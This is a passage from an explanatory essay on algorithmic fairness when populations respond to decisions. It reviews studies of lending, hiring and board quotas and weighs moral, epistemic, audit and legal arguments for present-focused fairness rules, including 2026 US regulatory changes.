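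The algorithm can learn much faster than the worst case. In a simulation, both loss and disparity fell over 2,000 iterations. Yin and colleagues also compared it with classifiers that retrain to maximise immediate reward, some with a penalty for disparity, in populations that imitate successful peers. The populations' features were either invented or based on US income data. In the income-based test, with 16 starting states and 150 rounds, these classifiers led to unequal qualification rates, while reinforcement learning led to high rates in both groups and a greater total reward. In another environment, the algorithm achieved this by giving up some reward at first.

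The myopic classifiers were weak baselines, however. In these comparisons, the reward counted the qualified people accepted, with no penalty for accepting unqualified people. Accepting everyone was therefore the best choice for a single round, and it satisfied demographic parity. But the simulated people became less qualified when acceptance was easy. A lender that lost money on defaults would be more cautious even if it never looked ahead, so the test probably exaggerates how much a real lender would gain from looking ahead.

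Yin and colleagues also tried R-TD3, a more flexible algorithm with no such guarantees. It raises the weight on fairness steadily from near zero to one during each episode. When the aim was equal qualification rates, both algorithms brought the groups' rates together, and R-TD3 had the lower average loss. L-UCBFair's guarantee assumes that the dynamics are linear in a known set of features. The researchers had to fit a neural network beforehand to approximate those features, so the dynamics were not entirely unknown when L-UCBFair started.

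### Making conflicting criteria compatible

Changing the population can also remove conflicts between fairness criteria. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and a lender accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group. This satisfies equalized odds, but the acceptance rates are 56% and 38%, which violates demographic parity. Among the people accepted, 86% in A and 63% in B are qualified, which violates sufficiency. If half of each group were qualified, the same rule would accept 50% of each group, and 80% of those accepted would be qualified, so all three criteria would hold.

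In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) prove that no hiring policy in their model can both create equal qualification rates and satisfy all three criteria afterwards. The model assumes that employers use a single score and that one group starts with lower skills or higher training costs. Closing the gap requires different cut-offs for the two groups, but equalized odds requires the same cut-off for both.

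It can become possible when employers consider several skills. Suppose a worker's productivity depends on the sum of two skills, one that training can improve and one that it cannot. The more weight an employer puts on the trainable skill, the more people train:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average skills at first (trainable, fixed) | 9, 12 | 10, 10 |
| Employer's weights | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Average skills after training | 10, 12 | 12, 10 |
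| Sum of skills | 22 | 22 |
| Average hiring score | 34 | 34 |

If individual skills vary around these averages in the same way in both groups, the groups end up equally productive, and their members are equally likely to be hired at every level of productivity. The extra weight on the trainable skill gives B a stronger incentive to train, and the lower weight on the fixed skill keeps the hiring scores comparable.

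But people with the same skills can receive different scores. Someone with skills of 10 and 12 would score 34 in group A and 32 in group B. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that their approach could help where unequal treatment is illegal. However, the fairness criteria it satisfies compare whole groups, and a law against using group membership in hiring could still forbid separate weights for each group.

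They tested an algorithm for finding such policies in a simulated labour market where the groups differed in both initial skills and training costs. They compared it with policies that equalised one criterion on the original population. The algorithm came close to satisfying both equalized odds and sufficiency on workers outside the training data. They attribute the remaining violations to sampling error.

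The algorithm requires an accurate model of how workers respond, including what training costs them, and a way to compute the best policy from that model. Somerstep and colleagues describe the first requirement as necessary but limiting, and propose combining their algorithm with future methods for estimating the response. A wrong estimate could make the policy useless. In the example, if B's workers trained only half as much as expected, they would end up one point behind A, as they started, and the employer would still score identical people differently.

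### Changing the penalty instead of the cut-off

An alternative is to change what happens to people after a decision. In the model of Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, a borrower's chance of repaying rises by $k$ after a payment on time and falls by $ck$ after a late one. A borrower with a chance $p$ of paying on time can therefore expect a change of

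$$k\,\big[\,p - c(1-p)\,\big]$$

People with better chances gain more. Zhang and Hosoi prove that if group A has better chances than group B throughout the distribution, no cut-off applied to both groups can narrow the gap between their average chances, as long as nobody's chance reaches 0% or 100%.

The five levels of creditworthiness from the one-round lending example illustrate this. Let $k$ be five percentage points and $c$ be 2. The cut-off that is best for both groups accepts everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. It raises A's average by 1.5 points and B's by 0.4. Halving the penalty for B alone would increase B's gain to 0.6 points, but B would still fall further behind A. The gap can close later because nobody in A can rise above 100%.

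Zhang and Hosoi compared three policies: changing only the cut-offs, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it by twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. They simulated 20 rounds of mortgage lending to Black and white applicants in Massachusetts, using 2021 applications and repayment risks estimated from 2017 loans. When $c$ was below 1, both groups' chances approached 100% and the choice of policy hardly mattered. When $c$ was above 1 and a large reduction was possible, reducing the penalty for everyone was best. If only a small reduction was possible, changing the cut-offs was best for a policymaker who mainly valued equality, and reducing the penalty for Black applicants alone was best for one who mainly valued total repayment.

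These recommendations need checking. As printed, the formula for comparing policies includes the size of each group's change but not its direction, so harming people could count as a gain. The model also leaves out the cost of reducing penalties and assumes that lenders would not respond by lending less. Zhang and Hosoi point out that real applicants do not reapply every round and that the data exclude people too poor to apply for a mortgage. But their general proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. Letting borrowers postpone payments in a crisis, or making a missed payment less damaging to their credit score, could help them without changing who gets a loan.

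### Tests that share the method's assumptions

In most of these studies, the simulated people respond in the way that the method expects:

| Study | Response that the method assumes | Response in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Chen | A group's record affects its training costs | No simulation |
| Raab and Liu | People imitate successful peers | The same |
| Raab and colleagues | Better service raises participation | An assumed participation curve |
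| Yin and colleagues | Learned, but linear in known features | People imitate successful peers |
| Somerstep and colleagues | People train according to the reward | The same |
| Zhang and Hosoi | Fixed gains and losses from payments | The same |

Such a simulation can show that a method works if its assumptions are right, but not whether it would still work if people behaved differently. The two methods that learn the response depend less on the designer's guess about it, but their tests also used simple, unchanging rules of behaviour.

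Recent research leaves open how much of the population's response an institution needs to model. Palit and colleagues conclude from their 2026 lending simulator that long-term equity requires both a learner that anticipates how people will respond and a fairness term that measures outcomes. However, one of their learners nearly closed the wealth gap without anticipating the response. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that a heavier fairness weight can sometimes benefit both sides. To find out whether it would, a lender needs to know how loans and refusals affect people near its break-even point, but it does not need to plan a sequence of policies. However, *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes earlier work showing that the usual penalties for long-term unfairness may fail when the population responds to the model. That work proposed other fairness mechanisms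 that fit into repeated retraining, so an institution may be able to keep retraining.

### Trying policies on people

To learn how people respond, an institution has to vary its policy and observe the results. This can be unethical, as Valdrighi and colleagues show with the example of deciding bail by a coin flip. Palit and colleagues argue that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would mean using lending rules expected to fail, which they consider indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. Yin and colleagues accept that only deployment could truly validate their approach, and that people might reasonably object to the unfairness or losses it caused.

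They guarantee a limit on the total harm done during learning, but only under assumptions that real populations may violate. Raab and colleagues rely on small changes instead, and suggest methods that limit cumulative unfairness for cases where temporary violations would be unacceptable. Palit and colleagues experiment in a simulator, which harms nobody but again requires assuming how the population will respond.

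Smaller changes also require tests on more people. In the video example, improving group 2's recommendations by 0.01 raises participation from about 40% to 45%. A standard test would need about 1,600 people in each version of the service to have an 80% chance of detecting this. For an improvement a tenth as large, it would need about 160,000. A small group may not have that many members. If everyone in a group has stopped applying, there is nobody to test. Palit and colleagues point out that it can then be impossible to use the data to distinguish between rules with different effects on wealth.

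A/B tests work best when each person responds only to their own treatment. They would miss much of the response in Raab and Liu's model, where someone may change strategy because a neighbour got a loan, and in Hu and Chen's model, where today's workers affect the education costs of the next generation. To measure those effects, researchers would have to assign different rules to whole communities and follow them for years.

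## The case for rules that look only at the present

An institution that knows people will respond to its decisions may still have good reasons to judge those decisions only by their present effects. It may believe it owes fair treatment to the people applying today, or that nobody can forecast the response well enough to act on it. It may need a rule that outsiders can check, and it has to obey laws about the decisions it makes now.

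A lending example helps to compare these reasons. Each year, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender. In group A 600 are qualified, and in group B 300 are. With a common cut-off, the lender accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, and the gap in qualification rates never closes. The lender could instead set a stricter cut-off for B for five years, accepting 70% of B's qualified applicants. Feedback control does this in a milder form. Assume that B's qualification rate then rises to 60% and the lender returns to a common cut-off.

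| Loans to qualified people in B | Common cut-off | Five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each year, years 1 to 5 | 240 | 210 |
| Each year from year 6 | 240 | 480 |

The plan denies loans to 150 qualified people in B over five years. After that, 240 more people get loans every year.

### What people are owed now

The moral argument for rules that look only at the present is that each applicant is entitled to fair treatment when the lender decides their case, and that later benefits to other people cannot cancel that entitlement. If both claims are true, the lender wrongs the 150 people it refuses, however many loans it makes afterwards.

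Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that the whole path a policy creates is open to moral judgment, not only its first step or its destination. They could still reject the five-year plan, because they say that a moral evaluation should acknowledge injustices along the way instead of assuming that the transition justifies them. They also point out that societies rarely reach a final state, so a gap that has closed may open again.

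In their account, paths can differ in timing, robustness and representation. Timing includes how quickly a policy works, who bears its early burdens and whether the institution can change course. If the lender could tell after two years that the plan was failing, it could stop after 60 wrongful refusals instead of 150. A slower policy, such as paying for training while keeping a common cut-off, might take ten years but wrong nobody.

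A path is robust if it leads to improvement under a wide range of conditions. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that a policy that reliably gets close to equality may be better than one that reaches it only if everything goes as expected. The five-year plan looks fragile by this standard, because 150 people would have lost loans for nothing if B's qualification rate did not respond.

Representation concerns what a model of the path includes and who decides what to include. The table above counts loans to qualified people but not what a refusal does to a family or a business. Choosing what to count is a value judgment, and Fazelpour and colleagues recommend drawing on people with different perspectives and aims. The lender might start by asking people in B whether they would accept five years of stricter treatment.

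Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general way to weigh harm to people today against benefits to people later, so their disagreement with the moral argument is narrower than it first appears. The 150 refusals count morally against the plan on both views, but they are decisive only under the moral argument. That argument would rule out even a one-week plan that prevented a gap lasting generations, which many people would find hard to accept.

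The moral argument also gives less support to fairness constraints than it may seem to, because its premises are about individuals, while demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are about group averages. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) notes that such criteria do not on their own give individuals meaningful guarantees. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) gives the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant. The judge satisfies all three criteria, since the rates they compare are zero in every group, but still wrongs anyone who deserved release. Someone who accepts the moral argument might therefore reject both the five-year plan and demographic parity, and defend a common cut-off instead.

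Demographic parity has a different moral defence. In a just world, the groups would be accepted at equal rates, so equalising the rates brings the actual world closer to a just one. Fazelpour and Lipton see this as a small-scale case of what political philosophers call ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just world and tries to bring the actual one closer to it. They object that gaps of the same kind can have different causes. In US higher education, for instance, the disparities between white and east Asian students and between white and Black students both violate demographic parity. The first favours east Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while the second results from discrimination. A rule that equalised all the rates would treat both disparities as the same problem.

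Fazelpour and Lipton prefer a non-ideal approach, which starts from a specific injustice and looks for its cause. It treats an ideal such as equal acceptance rates as a hypothesis about what would help, and revises the ideal if the hypothesis is wrong. Anyone who defends demographic parity this way has to predict the rule's effects.

### When nobody can predict the response

The argument from ignorance is that an institution should keep to a clear rule about the present because it cannot reliably predict how people will respond. It would need such a forecast to justify breaking the rule, and forecasts depend on assumptions that it usually cannot check.

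Chouldechova and Roth wrote that the predictions of most models in this area are "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made". Later work supports this. In Raab and Liu's model of imitation, changing one payoff can turn demographic parity from a trap for group B into a rule under which everyone eventually qualifies.

Fazelpour and colleagues discuss a more radical version of this argument by the social theorist Jon Elster. He considers it naive to expect to fine-tune an allocation scheme to take full account of people's responses. He also warns that people who already want a policy can look for a model that justifies it. He advises removing known sources of bias from the decision procedure and then accepting whatever results.

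Chouldechova and Roth, who described this brittleness, concluded instead that the models showed a need to consider long-term dynamics, even though the models gave no robust guidance on how to do it. They called for more research.

Assuming that people will not respond to a rule is also a forecast. If a lender adopts demographic parity to help group B and sets its cut-offs using last year's data, it is in effect predicting that B's qualification rate will stay at 30%. That prediction is as precise as any model's and often has less evidence behind it. This reply applies to anyone who defends a present rule by its expected benefits, but not to someone who thinks that equal treatment today is right in itself, because that view needs no forecast.

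Not knowing the direction of a response matters more than not knowing its size. Suppose the five-year plan has only a 10% chance of closing the gap and otherwise changes nothing. Over the ten years after it ends, the expected gain is 10% of 2,400 loans, or 240, which is more than the 150 lost. Now add a 10% chance that the plan backfires and nobody in B is qualified afterwards. The expected gain and loss after the plan cancel out, so the 150 refusals during it leave a net expected loss. For someone willing to add up gains and losses this way, the argument from ignorance is therefore strongest when the response could go either way. That is a realistic worry, since a quota in Utah led students to study more and guaranteed college places in Chile led them to study less.

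Elster's alternative still requires some forecasting. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that calling a procedure biased already implies some idea of what a good decision would be. Elster also accepts that even a good procedure can produce results that someone should overrule, and deciding when to do so means anticipating and evaluating outcomes. Such judgments take less precise knowledge than designing a policy around a predicted equilibrium. Experiments can reduce an institution's ignorance, but they have the ethical and practical problems described in the previous section.

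An institution that does rely on a forecast can at least make it easy to criticise. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) propose *dynamic fairness modelling*, in which decision-makers state their ethical goal in ordinary language, choose a formal measure of it, and then model the later effects of each policy. Others can then dispute the goal, the measure and the predicted effects separately.

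The main example is quotas for women on company boards, which Norway introduced in 2006 with a minimum of 40%. If the goal is balanced representation, the natural measure is demographic parity, although governments usually give companies several years to reach it instead of applying it to each appointment. Predictions about the effects of quotas conflict. Colleagues may assume that women appointed under a quota are less competent, or the new board members may become role models who encourage other women to compete.

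Schwöbel and Remmers test one assumption behind the pessimistic prediction, that there are hardly any qualified women to appoint. In 2019, 46% of women in the EU aged 30 to 34 had completed higher education, compared with 35% of men. This makes a general shortage of qualified women less plausible, though a degree is not the same as the experience boards look for.

Thinking about later effects also led Schwöbel and Remmers to revise the goal. They would not consider the quota a success if companies had to apply it forever to keep their boards balanced. They conclude that the aim should be to improve women's ability to compete, so that the quota eventually becomes unnecessary. Their method does not make the forecasts more accurate, and they acknowledge that early technical models of this kind usually rest on assumptions alone.

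### What an auditor can check

A rule protects people only if someone can tell when an institution breaks it. An auditor can check demographic parity today from a list of decisions and group memberships. Chouldechova and Roth list ease of verification among the advantages of statistical criteria, along with needing no assumptions about the data. Equal opportunity is an exception in lending, because outcomes for rejected applicants are missing. Nobody can check whether a promise of future equality has been kept until the date arrives, and a lender that misses the target can blame the economy.

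In year three of the five-year plan, an auditor would find that the lender accepts 70% of qualified applicants in B and 80% in A, and that the gap in qualification rates has not changed. A lender that simply discriminated against B could have the same records. Intermediate targets would help only if qualification rates began to change early enough to measure. So even someone who approved of the plan in principle might not want a regulator to allow it, because any discriminating lender could claim to have such a plan.

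Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), however, argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness measures lose their value when engineers optimise for them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A gap in acceptance or error rates can be a sign of underlying unfairness, such as biased records or a model that works badly for one group. Adjusting the cut-offs until the gap disappears may leave that unfairness in place.

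Suppose a hospital uses a test that detects 90% of cases of a disease in group A but only 70% in group B, with false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups. The hospital can satisfy equalized odds by ignoring the test for a random quarter of A's patients and treating a random tenth of that quarter instead. Detection in A falls to 70%, false alarms stay at 10%, and nobody in B is better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Weerts and colleagues note that it is easier to justify when places are limited, as in job interviews, because a place that someone in A loses can go to someone in B.

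This objection holds even if the population does not change in response, because the measure misleads as soon as the hospital optimises for it. Weerts and colleagues considered only direct, short-term effects. Fazelpour and colleagues describe a case, taken from Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, in which the population's response could make things worse. Lipton and colleagues used real computer science admissions data to test algorithms that must satisfy demographic parity without using an applicant's gender. The models relied heavily on the applicant's subfield, favouring subfields with more women and penalising those with fewer, which hurt women in the subfields where they were rarest. The models also gave every applicant a reason to misreport their subfield, and if applicants did so, the method would no longer produce parity.

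An audit can also look at too small a part of the system. Fazelpour and colleagues discuss simulations by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton in which only some employers follow demographic parity and job-seekers choose where to apply based on each type of employer's record. Suppose a compliant employer hires 60 of 300 applicants from each group, while another hires 100 of 500 from A and 10 of 50 from B. Both hire 20% of each group's applicants, so an auditor comparing those rates would find no difference, although the first employer hires six times as many people from B. In the simulations, one version of demographic parity quickly lost its overall benefit as the number of non-compliant employers grew. More robust versions tended to segregate the workforce, with disadvantaged candidates going to compliant employers and advantaged candidates to the others.

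Passing an audit can also protect a company from criticism it deserves. Fazelpour and Lipton warn that a company can choose one parity measure and present it as a certificate of fairness. They cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone.

These objections weaken the argument from accountability, but they are not a reason to prefer long-term promises to present measures, because Goodhart's law applies to long-term targets too. A lender that had to equalise qualification rates could redefine "qualified" or make loans that held back the better-off group. Zezulka and Genin argue that a policy that succeeds in changing outcomes can violate equalized odds, so a failed audit can also be misleading. A sensible compromise is to keep publishing present measures without assuming that a system with no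 gap is fair. A gap would be a reason to investigate, which is the use Fazelpour and Lipton see for these measures.

### Legal limits

Legally, an institution may have little choice. If courts and regulators judge its present outcomes and forbid separate cut-offs for different groups, it cannot give up equality today for a better equilibrium later. American employment law imposes both constraints. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote *disparate impact* into statute, so an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending to discriminate, unless business needs justify the practice. The same act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

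The second rule restricts present-normative interventions as much as forward-looking ones. When groups have different score distributions, demographic parity generally requires separate cut-offs, just as the five-year plan does. The legal argument therefore supports a common cut-off more than it supports fairness constraints.

A common cut-off does not always treat people equally. Weerts and colleagues consider a case in which biased appraisals lower the scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. If the bias is five points and the cut-off is 60, people in that group need a true level of 65 to pass. A separate cut-off of 55 for that group would hold everyone to the same real standard, but an employer that used it would risk breaking the law.

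In lending, the US government has largely abandoned the test of present outcomes. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's interpretation of the law. The rule also limits programmes designed to extend credit to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for these programmes, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

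Two organisations sued over the rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. They object, among other things, that the rule narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying. That ban matters for induced dynamics because it affects who applies.

Other agencies have made similar changes. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In employment, disparate impact is in the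 statute, so an agency cannot repeal it but can withdraw its guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to do this to the White House for review.

The same commission has voted to propose ending employers' reports on workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. This could affect long-term research more than present audits. Employers can still count their own staff, but Miller's study of federal contractors relied on such reports.

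Some legal scholars want the law to pay more attention to later effects. Keswani and Celis (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, distinguish two principles in American law. *Anti-classification* forbids decisions based on characteristics such as race, while *anti-subordination* requires institutions to dismantle the hierarchies that keep some groups in a lower position, even if that means taking race into account. They argue that most fairness constraints follow the first principle and, like it, neglect later effects. They cite the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools, after which white families in the South set up private schools and districts dismissed many qualified Black teachers as schools merged. The example shows that a legal rule can produce harmful responses, but it does not justify delaying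 desegregation until someone had modelled the consequences.

Laws written specifically for algorithms differ in how much they account for future effects. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a recent bias audit. The audit compares groups' selection rates, as demographic parity does, but the law doesn't limit how much those rates can differ.

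Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The requirement was originally due to apply to hiring and credit-scoring systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. The provision suits a speech recogniser that keeps learning from the users who remain after its errors drive others away, but it is harder to apply when the data are accurate and the people themselves have changed, such as borrowers who are less able to repay after a loan they should not have received.
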